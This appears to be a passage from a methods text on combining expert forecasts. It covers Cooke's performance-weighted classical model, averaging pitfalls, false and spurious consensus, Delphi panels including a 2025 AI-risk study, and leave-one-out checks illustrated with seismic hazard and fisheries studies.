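In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined 10,189 expert forecasts from 40 panels for which the true values are known. The average of one panel's guesses was wrong by eight orders of magnitude. Across 49 panels from an earlier study, averaging the experts' best guesses gave a mean error of 1,472 times the true value. Taking the median of a linear pool of the experts' whole probability distributions instead reduced the mean error to 3.8 times the true value.

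A few enormous misses account for most of that difference. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, put the improvement from pooling distributions at 46%, or 65% if the better experts get more weight. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, concludes that analysts should never combine best guesses from several experts, only their distributions. This warning applies to estimates of quantities, not to probabilities of yes-or-no events, which already express the expert's uncertainty and can't exceed 1.

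Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges can also produce a range that every expert considers very unlikely. If one expert's 90% range for the number of groups is 10 to 20 and another's is 1,000 to 2,000, the averaged range is 505 to 1,010. A linear pool of their distributions would have a peak in each expert's range, so anyone who saw it would notice the disagreement.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that averaging experts' ranges produced distributions that failed a standard test of accuracy against the true values, at the 5% level, in 18 of 33 panels. The IDEA protocol also takes plain averages of ranges, which is risky when the experts still differ by orders of magnitude after the discussion.

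### Weighting experts by past performance

All the examples so far give the experts equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known alternative, which he calls the classical model. Each expert answers the questions of interest and some seed questions, which are test questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. In the hacking example, a seed question might be how many days a sample of firms took last year to install a certain patch.

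For each question, an expert usually gives three values. She thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. The three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If her probabilities are accurate, over many questions 5% of the true answers will fall in the first bin, 45% in each of the next two and 5% in the last.

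The calibration score measures how well the expert's results fit that pattern. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the calculation. The analyst first calculates T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ), where N is the number of test questions, sₖ is the share of true answers in bin k, and pₖ is the expected share. The score is the approximate probability that an expert with accurate probabilities would get a T at least this large by chance.

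The information score is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If bin k covers a share rₖ of that interval, the expert's score for the question is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ). The analyst then averages this score over all questions. For quantities that could differ by factors of ten, she can measure the interval on a logarithmic scale.

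An expert's weight is zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off, and otherwise proportional to the product of her two scores. The analyst forms a linear pool with these weights, scores the pool on the test questions as if it were another expert, and chooses the cut-off that gives the pool the highest score.

Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, answer ten test questions. Ana's bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers, so her calibration score is 0.83. Ben's contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten answers fall outside his 90% ranges and his calibration score is 0.0018. If Ana's ranges typically cover 40% of the interval and Ben's cover 20%, their information scores are 0.55 and 1.15. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.456 for Ana and 0.002 for Ben, so Ana gets 99.5% of the weight even though Ben's ranges are half as wide.

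Gaps like this are common. Colson and Cooke say that calibration scores typically vary by four orders of magnitude in a panel of five experts with ten test questions. Their paper *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the same 33 panels were statistically accurate. In 12 of those panels, the most commonly used version of the weights produced the same scores as the best expert alone, so the result depended heavily on whether the organisers invited that person.

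### Whether the weights improve the answers

The weighted pool beat the equally weighted one in 32 of the 33 panels when tested on the questions used to set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises early comparisons of this sort for using the method's own formula, the product of calibration and information, to measure performance, and for testing on the same questions that had set the weights.

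Ideally, researchers would score the pools on the questions the panel was convened to answer, but the true answers seldom become known. They therefore use some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the pools. Colson and Cooke review earlier tests of this kind by Robert Clemen, by Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng, by Cooke himself, and by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues, and add their own. The tests use overlapping sets of panels, so the rows below are not independent.

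| Test | Panels | How the questions were divided | Weighted pool compared with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen (2008) | 14 | One left out at a time | Better in 9 panels, not significant |
| Lin and Cheng (2008) | 28 | One left out at a time | Significantly better |
| Lin and Cheng (2009) | 40 | One left out at a time | No significant difference |
| Cooke (2008) | 13 | In half | Better in 20 of 26 comparisons |
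| Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) | 62 | Every possible way | Better in 45 panels |
| Colson and Cooke (2017) | 33 | 80% to set the weights | Better in 26 panels |

If the two kinds of pool were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins in 33 would be about 0.001. Colson and Cooke then combine their panels with those of Eggstaff and colleagues, after removing overlaps. This time they average over every way of dividing the questions, and they count 54 wins in 73.

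Cooke replies that the weaker results from leaving out one question at a time reflect a bias, because leaving out a question always favours whoever answered it badly. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, and the pool gives tails 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the pool gives the missing tail only 32%. The bias is real, but this example exaggerates it, since the experts are exactly tied and a single toss decides which of them gets more weight. Colson and Cooke also point out that Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those that Cooke's software produced.

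The weighted pool's wins came from its narrower distributions. Even with 80% of the questions used to set the weights, its calibration score on the remaining questions was only 75% of the equally weighted pool's, but its information score was about twice as high, so the product of the two scores favoured it. Someone planning for rare, very damaging outcomes might reasonably prefer the equally weighted pool, which is wider and better calibrated.

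Eggstaff and colleagues used a measure that doesn't depend on the method's own formula, and found that the true value was closer to the weighted pool's median in 74% of 75 million predictions. But those predictions all come from the same few dozen panels, divided in different ways, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

Other critics object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, which is one that gives an expert her best expected score when she states what she really believes. Cooke answers that his combined score has this property in the long run, over many questions. Panels rarely have that many questions, and removing just one can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a related objection by Bolger and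 Rowe that the weights are uncertain, a problem that equal weights avoid.

Calleo adds that the calibration score treats the test questions as independent when they often are not. If ten questions are about cyberattacks in the same year, an expert can get all ten wrong because that year was unexpectedly quiet. In Calleo's simulations, dependence caused a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts to reject up to 68%. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Calleo also reanalysed 45 published studies and found that allowing for plausible amounts of dependence moved more than 5% of the total weight in 29% to 44% of them, so in most of the studies the weights changed only slightly.

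A more serious problem for causal models is the choice of test questions. An influence strength describes what would happen if somebody changed a cause, and analysts can rarely look up its true value. An expert who knows how quickly firms patched last year may still misjudge how much damage faster patching would prevent. The cross-validation studies are fairly good evidence for weighting experts by performance when they estimate measurable quantities, but they do not show that the same weights work for influence strengths. A cautious analyst would calculate the result with equal weights first, then with performance weights, and show both.

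### What to show besides the pooled number

Suppose that restricting the hacking model would prevent the billion-dollar attack that the five experts considered at the start. The restriction then saves $100,000 a year by the lowest estimate, $1 million by the next two, $10 million by the fourth and $100 million by the highest. The combined estimate is $22 million with the linear pool, $2.6 million with the geometric pool and $1 million with the median. If the restriction costs $5 million, it is worthwhile only under the linear pool.

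An official who saw only the figure of 2.2% would not know that four of the five experts gave lower figures, or that the fifth contributed 89% of the total. The analyst should therefore show each expert's own result and the spread from lowest to highest, here a factor of 1,000. She should also state the pooling rule, the weights, whether she pooled before or after the calculation, and whether the recommendation changes with any of these choices.

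Separate results also make mistakes easier to find. *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* describes a test in which thirteen European research groups received the same data about Chernobyl fallout and estimated how much radioactive caesium people had in their bodies. One group's prediction for 1989 was nearly perfect. Another group's was too high for 1987, because it overestimated how much caesium people ate, and too low for 1989, because it wrongly assumed that farmers would till the soil. From an average alone, nobody could have traced either error to its cause.

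When the result is a product of several steps, the analyst can also show how much each step contributes to the spread, because powers of ten add when probabilities multiply. The two experts who gave 0.5 and 0.1 for each of three steps are a factor of 125 apart, or 2.1 powers of ten, and each step contributes 0.7. If one step contributed 1.9 of the 2.1, the group would know to discuss that step again.

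## When agreement in the group is only apparent

Estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000 at least show the analyst that her experts disagree. Matching estimates can hide a disagreement that matters just as much. False consensus here means reported agreement that hides disagreement about meanings, causes or strengths, and it can arise in four ways:

- Shared words with different meanings: Two experts both give an 80% chance that the hacking model will be "freely available". One means that anyone can download it, the other that it runs on an ordinary laptop.
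- Conformity: An expert thinks that criminal groups leak the model to the public. She deletes her arrow after seeing that eleven colleagues left it out, although none of them has given a reason.
- Incompatible reasons: Two experts both put the chance of a billion-dollar attack at 9%, but each considers likely the step that the other considers unlikely.
- The summary statistic: Half the panel answers 1% and half answers 19%. The analyst reports that "experts put the risk at 10%", which none of them believes.

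A false consensus on a panel is different from what psychologists call the "false consensus effect", the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own view. In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed guessed that 62% of other students would agree too, while those who refused guessed 33%. A panel can reach a false consensus even if every member knows exactly what the others answered. But the effect can make the problem worse, because an expert who assumes that everyone uses a word as she does won't define it.

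### The same 9% from opposite beliefs

Suppose a billion-dollar attack requires criminals to obtain the hacking model and defenders then to fail to stop them. Two experts both put the chance of an attack at 0.09, but for different reasons. One gives the two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, because she thinks that criminals eventually get hold of everything but that defenders usually cope. The other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, because he trusts the model's security and little else.

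Two safeguards are available. Access controls would hold the probability of the first step to 0.1, and faster patching would do the same for the second.

| | No safeguard | Access controls | Faster patching | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert (0.9, then 0.1) | 9% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Second expert (0.1, then 0.9) | 9% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| Model with averaged steps (0.5, then 0.5) | 25% | 5% | 5% | 1% |

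Each expert thinks the other's safeguard is worthless. If each attack does $1 billion of damage, the first expert estimates that access controls save $80 million a year, and the second estimates that they save nothing. In the model with averaged steps, the saving is $200 million. If access controls cost $100 million a year, they are therefore worth buying under that model, although neither expert thinks so.

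Averaging the experts' final results instead gives 9%, which is a good forecast if either expert is right. But an official who sees only the 9% will think the panel agrees, and she won't be able to tell which safeguard to buy. Taking the geometric mean of each step without rescaling also gives 9%, since both steps become 0.3, but it makes the two safeguards look equally good.

Some actions don't expose the disagreement. A safeguard that halved the chance of either step would reduce the risk to 4.5% by both experts' estimates, so they could both recommend it without resolving their disagreement. To find out how far an agreement extends, the analyst can ask each expert to estimate the result under each available action and under no action.

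### Mongin's argument

Philippe Mongin called agreement on incompatible grounds "spurious unanimity". The memorial article *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin used the idea to argue against the Pareto principle, a basic rule of welfare economics under which society should prefer one option to another if everyone does.

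Mongin's main example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens of the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end their backward way of life. The rest want it because they expect it to be slightly more convenient and not to threaten a way of life they treasure. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the citizens agree, and they all do. Mongin argues that the organisation should give their agreement no weight.

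The organisation needs a reason to prefer building the bridge, and the citizens' preference alone isn't one. It has to look at why they want the bridge, and their reasons contradict each other. Their unanimity therefore doesn't oblige the organisation to build or to refuse. Such cases are not rare. In the standard theory of rational choice, if two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they will agree on infinitely many choices for opposite reasons.

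The argument still applies to the two hacking experts, even though they disagree only about the facts, while the citizens also disagree about what they want. An official choosing a safeguard needs a reason to think it will work, and the experts' reasons for their shared 9% estimate support different safeguards.

One reply is to narrow the Pareto principle so that unanimity counts only when people also agree on the probabilities and on the value of the outcomes. This would also avoid a known contradiction. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts economists' proof that if people's beliefs differ, a group that follows standard rational choice can respect every unanimous preference only by letting one person dictate. The paper proves a similar result for groups allowed to follow much more flexible rules. *Reservation of Judgment and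 Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that even when two politicians consider the same range of probabilities possible, their agreement can be spurious because their tastes differ. It explores counting unanimity only where tastes are shared.

Mongin found a problem with the narrower principle, too. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An official then asks each of them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball knows that the total is even only if the other person also drew white, so she answers 10%. If both answer 10%, any average of their answers is also 10%. But both must have drawn white balls, so the total is two and the correct probability is 100%.

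The two people can correct this mistake if they hear each other's answers, because each can then work out what the other saw. Mongin conjectured that in harder cases, no fixed number of exchanges would always be enough. His example is a good argument for a second Delphi round and for having experts state their evidence along with their numbers.

Geometric pooling can also solve the problem, but only if the analyst asks for enough detail. Each person has ruled out every pair of draws in which her own ball was black, so pooling the probabilities of the four possible pairs leaves only the pair with two white balls. Pooling only the answers to "even or odd?" gives 10% again. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) makes the same point about bets on a horse race, and adds that people's beliefs can differ for reasons other than private information.

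Another reply is that agreement deserves more respect when the decision maker trusts the panel as a whole. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* defends unanimity on this condition and accepts that a decision maker who thinks every expert is too optimistic may reject an option they all favour. The condition helps with a panel whose members might all be biased in one direction, but not with the 9%, because an official who fully trusts both hacking experts still has to choose between their safeguards.

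### Whether discussion improves accuracy or only agreement

The answers of a Delphi panel usually move closer together between rounds, but this is not evidence that they have moved closer to the truth. The squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. Suppose three experts estimate a quantity whose true value is 20, and answer 10, 20 and 60. Their average is 30. After seeing one another's answers, they change them to 25, 30 and 35. The members' average squared error has fallen from 567 to 117, so they are on average much closer to the truth. But their average answer is still 30, so the pooled answer is as wrong as before, even though the panel looks more reliable.

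In practice, Delphi often makes the average more accurate as well. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, reviewed experiments that compared Delphi panels with the simple average of judgments from people who had never interacted. The Delphi panels were more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two.

The improvement does not always come from better arguments. Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011) asked whether Delphi makes forecasts more accurate or merely induces consensus. They found that the majority's opinion most strongly influenced whether people changed their answers, even when they could see one another's reasons. Following the majority improves accuracy when the majority is right, but leads people to abandon correct answers when it is wrong.

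In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between attempts, some saw nothing, some saw the group's average, and some saw everyone's answers. Seeing other people's answers reduced the spread of their estimates without significantly improving the group's accuracy, and it made the students more confident.

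In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) recruited 1,360 people online and divided them into groups of 40. Each person made an estimate and then revised it twice. In some groups, each person saw the average answer of the same number of neighbours. The average estimate in these groups became more accurate because the people with the worst first estimates revised theirs the most. In other groups, everyone saw one person's answer, and the group average moved towards that answer whether or not it was accurate.

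The spread shrank in both experiments, so an analyst cannot tell from a smaller spread which of the two situations she is in. The second experiment suggests that she should give every member's answer equal prominence. Anonymity helps with that, but a long, eloquent comment or a facilitator's summary can still make one view more prominent. Both experiments used quantities with known answers, which members of the public could roughly guess. People who know little about the length of a border may realise this and defer to others, but it is less clear that experts with a mistaken theory of how criminals behave will do the same.

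Experts seeking agreement can leave out effects they cannot agree on. In 2007, for example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists could not yet model it well enough to agree on it. The panel stated this and warned that larger rises were possible, but an engineer who designed a sea wall from the range alone would have assumed no acceleration.

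*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that governments by then needed a full account of the uncertainty, including the extreme possibilities that consensus tends to play down, more than they needed another consensus. Leaving the acceleration out of the range hides some of that uncertainty, just as keeping only the arrows that every expert drew hides some of the uncertainty in a causal model.

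### A Delphi study of 272 AI experts

The largest recent Delphi study of AI risk shows how several kinds of false consensus can arise in one project. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three online rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks in their own fields, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant harm such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

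After the first round, the experts saw charts of the group's answers, other experts' comments and summaries written by an AI system. This material could steer them much as a facilitator can. The form already contained their own earlier answers. In some published comments, experts explain why they changed their minds. One expert raised the ratings for competition between AI developers after reading that it could lead them to cut corners on safety. Another kept a high rating against the majority, arguing that no company or government has a reliable way to check facts on a large scale.

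The main text does not compare the first-round ratings with the final ones, so it does not show how far the panel converged. It also does not describe the 58 people (21%) who did not complete all three rounds. If sceptics were more likely to leave, the average risk rating would have risen without anyone changing an answer, but if people left because they ran out of time, their departure would matter little. Saeri and colleagues have put their data online, so other researchers may be able to check. The form was also pre-filled, so an expert who left an answer unchanged may have been convinced of it or just tired.

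The comments show that experts read some questions differently. One rated regulators as only "minimally responsible" for addressing fraud, arguing that calling them responsible is like holding judges responsible for crimes. Others gave regulators a high rating because only they can impose rules. One expert insisted that users are not "vulnerable" to attacks on AI systems because developers are the ones exposed, even though users suffer the consequences. Another asked whether harm meant all harm involving AI, or only harm that would not have happened without it.

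The threshold for catastrophe was also ambiguous. Some comments put it at $20 billion a year, apparently by dividing $100 billion by the five years of the forecast. One comment claimed that ordinary online fraud had already reached that threshold. An expert who held the same beliefs about fraud but imagined a single disaster costing over $100 billion would give a far lower probability.

The experts may also have agreed for different reasons when they rated responsibility. They mostly agreed that developers of general-purpose AI are highly or primarily responsible for addressing the risks, but the definition of responsibility combined who ought to act, who is able to act, and who causes the harm. An expert who thinks developers cause the harm might favour making them pay for it, while one who thinks only that they have the best engineers might favour giving them public money. Both could give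 developers the highest rating. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask about the three parts separately.

The experts' opinions varied widely around the averages. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public website, reports the result as what "experts judged". The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval describes only the uncertainty about the average. If all 120 experts in that field answered, it implies a standard deviation between them of about 27 percentage points. Since nobody can answer below zero, many of them were probably well below 21.5% and some far above it. The paper also reports that the experts diverged sharply on how likely the catastrophic outcomes are.

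The finding that experts agree most about extreme cases comes partly from the definition of consensus. The panel reached consensus in 81% of the cases where the median answer was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". Consensus on the five-point scales required at least 90% of the answers to lie within one point of the median and more than a set share to fall exactly on it. That share is 60% in the main text and 50% in the supplement. When the median is at the top of the scale, more than half of the answers must be there too, so the 50% requirement is met automatically, which isn't guaranteed when the median is in the middle.

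Readers can also learn little about causes from the separate ratings. Some of the 24 risks could cause others, as noted in several comments. One expert called governance failure a direct cause of racing between developers and of unsafe releases. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid might count as a cyberattack, a dangerous capability, a result of competition and a failure of governance. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent, but only 10% if all 18 were names for the same event. The study did not assess the joint probability, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the ratings into one figure.

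Asking the experts to imagine "pragmatic mitigations" did not reveal which causal graph they had in mind. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from about 17% to 7% for competitive dynamics and from about 22% to 12% for dangerous capabilities. These ratings fit a graph in which competition leads developers to build dangerous systems, so that slowing the race would reduce both risks. They also fit a graph in which dangerous capabilities start the race, because governments want them, and slowing it would do less. The experts may also have imagined different policies, since the question described the mitigations only as pragmatic and cost-effective.

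Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that estimates without causal scenarios cannot give a comprehensive picture of risk. The Delphi study is useful evidence of which risks worry its panel, even if AI specialists tend to give higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. But an official could not use it to decide which safeguard to buy.

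### Keeping disagreement visible

An analyst can guard against conformity by keeping every expert's first-round graph and calculating what each action would achieve on those graphs as well as on the final ones. Suppose that restricting release of the hacking model is worthwhile on seven of twelve first-round graphs and on all twelve final ones. She should ask the five experts who changed their graphs why. If they learned that criminal groups have never obtained such a model before its release, the new agreement is stronger evidence than the original majority. If they changed their graphs only because they were outnumbered, she should still treat the panel as split seven to five. The comparison should include the first-round graphs of experts who later dropped out.

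This record takes little effort to keep, and software such as BARD already makes members publish their own work before they see anyone else's. But the record cannot reveal a misunderstanding that was there from the start, because two experts who use a word differently may draw identical graphs in every round.

Written reasons for each arrow can expose such misunderstandings and show when experts agree for incompatible reasons. The expert should say how the cause produces the effect and what evidence would persuade her to remove the arrow. Sharing reasons may also improve the revisions. In an experiment by Rowe and Wright (1996), people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only statistics, but their changes tended to be improvements. Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues found that the majority had the strongest influence even when people could read reasons,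 so the facilitator might show the reasons before the vote count.

Collecting reasons takes time, and people can invent them afterwards to justify a guess. A panel will not carefully explain every possible arrow, so the analyst can ask only about those whose presence, absence or direction would change the recommended action. She should include arrows that experts left out, because an expert may have omitted one for a reason nobody has heard.

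Publishing minority models keeps them from being lost in a summary. But a company that opposes a restriction could quote the one graph on which the restriction is useless, and readers may take a lone expert's mistake as seriously as everyone else's view. Printing the number of supporters and the main objection beside each model would help. A sensible rule is to publish any graph that would reverse the recommendation and leave the others in an appendix. For the panel on hacking, the summary would then need at least one extra line saying that restricting release has no benefit if the criminal groups are the source of the leaks.

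## How the result depends on who is in the group

Suppose an analyst asks five experts for the chance that criminals will use a freely available hacking model for a billion-dollar attack within a year. Four answer 0.001 and the fifth answers 0.5, so the mean is about 0.101. If the fifth expert had declined the invitation, the mean would have been 0.001. Assuming that restricting the model's release would prevent the attack, the expected savings for the year are about $101 million with her on the panel and $1 million without her. A restriction that costs $20 million would therefore look worthwhile only if she took part.

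| | All five experts | Without the fifth | Without one of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10% | 0.1% | 13% |
| Geometric mean (not rescaled) | 0.35% | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

### Leaving out one expert at a time

The table is a small leave-one-out analysis. The analyst recalculates the result without each expert in turn and reports how far it moves and whether the recommendation changes. With a causal model, she has to repeat the whole analysis, including any vote on which arrows to include, because leaving one person out can remove an arrow as well as change a number. She should use first-round answers if she has them, because an expert who persuaded the others in discussion still influences their final answers after the analyst removes that expert's answers.

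An expert whose answer shifts the result a lot is not necessarily wrong. The fifth expert may be the only one who has watched a criminal group use such a model. Her answer does not show in the median at all, so an analyst who prefers the median should still run the analysis on the mean to find out whom to question further.

Leaving out one person at a time can understate the combined influence of two people who think alike. If eight experts answer 0.001 and two answer 0.5, the mean is again 0.10. It falls only to 0.056 without one of the two, but to 0.001 without both. The analyst should therefore also leave out whole groups, such as everyone from one employer, field or school of thought.

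### Experts who count as fewer than their number

Suppose the four experts who answered 0.001 all took the figure from the same insurance report. The panel then has two sources of information, and the analyst might reasonably count the four as one expert. Doing so raises the mean from 10% to 25%. It also raises the median from 0.1% to 25%, although the fifth expert had seemed to have little influence on the median.

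Experts usually share only part of their training and evidence. If their errors are equally large on average and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the mean of n experts is as accurate as the mean of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, five experts are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, 20 to 1.9, and a thousand to fewer than two. Adding one person whose errors are unrelated to those of the first five raises the number from 1.7 to 2.25, while adding fifteen more experts with the same correlation raises it only to 1.9.

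Analysts rarely learn the true influence strengths, so they can seldom measure how correlated the experts' errors are. But they can ask each expert where they trained, which reports they relied on and whose judgment they trust, and then group experts with similar answers. Weighting experts by past performance does not correct for shared errors, since two people who rely on the same good source will both get high weights.

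### Two studies of the same earthquakes

In the 1980s, two organisations estimated how strongly earthquakes might shake nuclear power plants in the central and eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied 69 sites for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which works for the electricity industry, studied 56, according to the NRC's *Issue 194*. Instruments had recorded few strong earthquakes in the region, so both studies relied on experts to judge where earthquakes start, how large they get and how quickly the shaking weakens with distance.

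The two studies' mean estimates differed significantly at most sites, but their medians were much closer. *An Interim Recommendation for DOE Use* (Cornell, 1991) compared estimates for about 70 sites and also found similar central estimates but quite different estimates of the uncertainty around them.

Livermore consulted eleven experts on the sources of earthquakes and five on ground motion. It ran 50 simulations for each of the 55 possible pairings, so each ground-motion expert influenced a fifth of the 2,750 results. One ground-motion expert, known as Expert 5, relied entirely on a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the other models did. The other four ground-motion experts gave that model no weight.

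The managers of a uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, asked Livermore to calculate the hazard there with and without Expert 5. Risk Engineering's *Seismic Hazard Evaluation for the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant, Paducah, Kentucky* (1991) gives both results. The table shows the level of shaking on rock that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being exceeded each year, by the median estimate:

| | EPRI | Livermore without Expert 5 | Livermore with all five | Risk Engineering's own analysis |
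|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak ground acceleration, as a fraction of gravity | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Response of a structure that sways once a second (cm per second) | 6.6 | 14 | 21 | 25 |

Expert 5 accounts for more than half of the gap between Livermore and EPRI in the first row and about half of it in the second. When Risk Engineering pooled the two studies with equal weights, the median acceleration was 0.22 with or without Expert 5.

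These figures are medians. Expert 5's input mattered most at the high end of the range, which affects a mean more than a median. The US Department of Energy (DOE) had to choose which estimates to use for its own facilities. DOE (1992) noted that Expert 5's input could dominate the highest estimates, especially for sites on rock, and judged the medians from both studies to be the most stable results.

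There were good reasons to distrust the model. It combined two statistical relationships, one between distance and an earthquake's intensity (how strongly people feel it and how much damage it does), and one between intensity and ground acceleration in California. Substituting one fitted relationship into the other makes shaking appear to depend less on distance than it does. Recordings from the eastern United States confirmed that the model greatly overestimated shaking, particularly more than 20 kilometres from the source. An analyst who wanted to drop the fifth hacking expert would have no such recordings, and could point to little except the other experts' disagreement with her.

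EPRI had closer agreement, but DOE thought it might have understated the uncertainty by holding a workshop and then selecting three ground-motion models. The two studies also used some of the same experts, as DOE pointed out, so their similar medians are weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

Both studies also treated each earthquake as coming from a single point. Paducah lies near the New Madrid seismic zone, where a large earthquake could rupture a long stretch of fault. Risk Engineering therefore ran a third analysis that allowed for long ruptures, and considered its results definitive for the site. In the first row of the table, these results are as high as Livermore's with all five experts, and in the second row they are higher. Removing Expert 5 moved Livermore's results further from Risk Engineering's, even though that expert's model was bad. No leave-one-out analysis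 could have revealed the error of treating earthquakes as points, because every expert's results contained it.

### What the seismic committee proposed

The NRC, DOE and EPRI then sponsored a seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee to recommend how such studies should use experts. In the committee's report, *Recommendations for PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis), Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) concluded that many of the main pitfalls were in the procedure, not the earth science. They described four levels of study, each involving more experts than the last. At the highest level, a small team called the technical facilitator/integrator questions a panel of experts, leads its discussions and takes responsibility for the combined result.

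The team should invite enough people to the first workshop that adding another would not bring in a substantially different method or interpretation. It should look for both respected generalists who are not attached to one approach and specialists who can explain their methods clearly. Budnitz and colleagues advise choosing a diverse group over a well-behaved one if the team cannot have both. In their experience, scientists who disagree strongly can still meet without rancour if the meeting is well organised.

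At the second, smaller workshop, proponents present results from particular models, and the panel members evaluate all of them. Each member then advises the team on how belief is distributed across the informed technical community, including people not at the workshop.

That last question makes the result depend less on who is invited. Suppose all five hacking experts agree that only 1% of specialists would answer 0.5 and the rest would answer 0.001. The mean for the whole community is then about 0.006, whether or not the fifth expert attends. She can keep her own estimate of 0.5 while accepting that few of her colleagues share it.

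The committee hoped that discussion would usually make equal weights appropriate. If one interpretation remains far from the rest and equal weights would misrepresent the community, the team may give that interpretation less weight. The sponsors preferred this to letting a single outlier determine the hazard estimate. But it gives the team considerable power. Budnitz and colleagues try to limit that power by requiring independent peer review and insisting that the team is not a "super-expert" with the final word on the science.

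A community's opinion can still be wrong, and somebody has to decide who belongs to the community. Ground-motion seismologists were a small group who knew each other's work. People who study AI risk include machine-learning researchers, security specialists, economists and professional forecasters, and each might describe a different community. The new procedure also didn't settle the hazard estimates immediately. According to the NRC, a draft report on its trial use at the Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee gave a higher estimate than Livermore's revised study.

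### Pooling maps from different kinds of people

Two studies of fisheries tested how a group's composition affects its causal maps. In *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-Ecological Systems* (2020), Aminpour, Gray and colleagues collected fuzzy cognitive maps of a German pike fishery from people who fished there or helped manage it. The average map from a mixed crowd came close to scientists' understanding of the fishery, and closer than the averages from more uniform groups.

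A larger crowd could still do worse than a smaller one when the researchers averaged all its maps together, but larger crowds did better when they averaged first within each type of stakeholder and then across the types. To see why this might happen, suppose 90 anglers give the arrow from fishing to the pike population a weight of -0.2, and ten managers give it -0.8. The plain average is -0.26, and each new angler moves it closer to -0.2. Averaging by type gives -0.5 however many anglers take part. The analyst must decide which types to recognise, though, and splitting the managers into two types would move the average to -0.6.

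Aminpour and colleagues studied the striped bass fishery in Massachusetts in *The Diversity Bonus in Pooling Local Knowledge about Complex Problems* (2021). Groups that mixed recreational fishers, commercial fishers and managers produced maps that were more complex and closer to scientific opinion than those of less diverse groups.

Both studies used another group's judgment as the benchmark. If fishers knew about an influence that the scientists had overlooked, including it would have lowered the fishers' score. The results are good evidence that mixing types of stakeholder recovers more of what scientists know, which is useful where there are no scientists to ask. To find out whether it also corrects scientists' mistakes, researchers would have to test the groups' models against the fishery itself, for example by using them to predict how the stock responds to a new catch limit.

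### Who was asked about AI catastrophe

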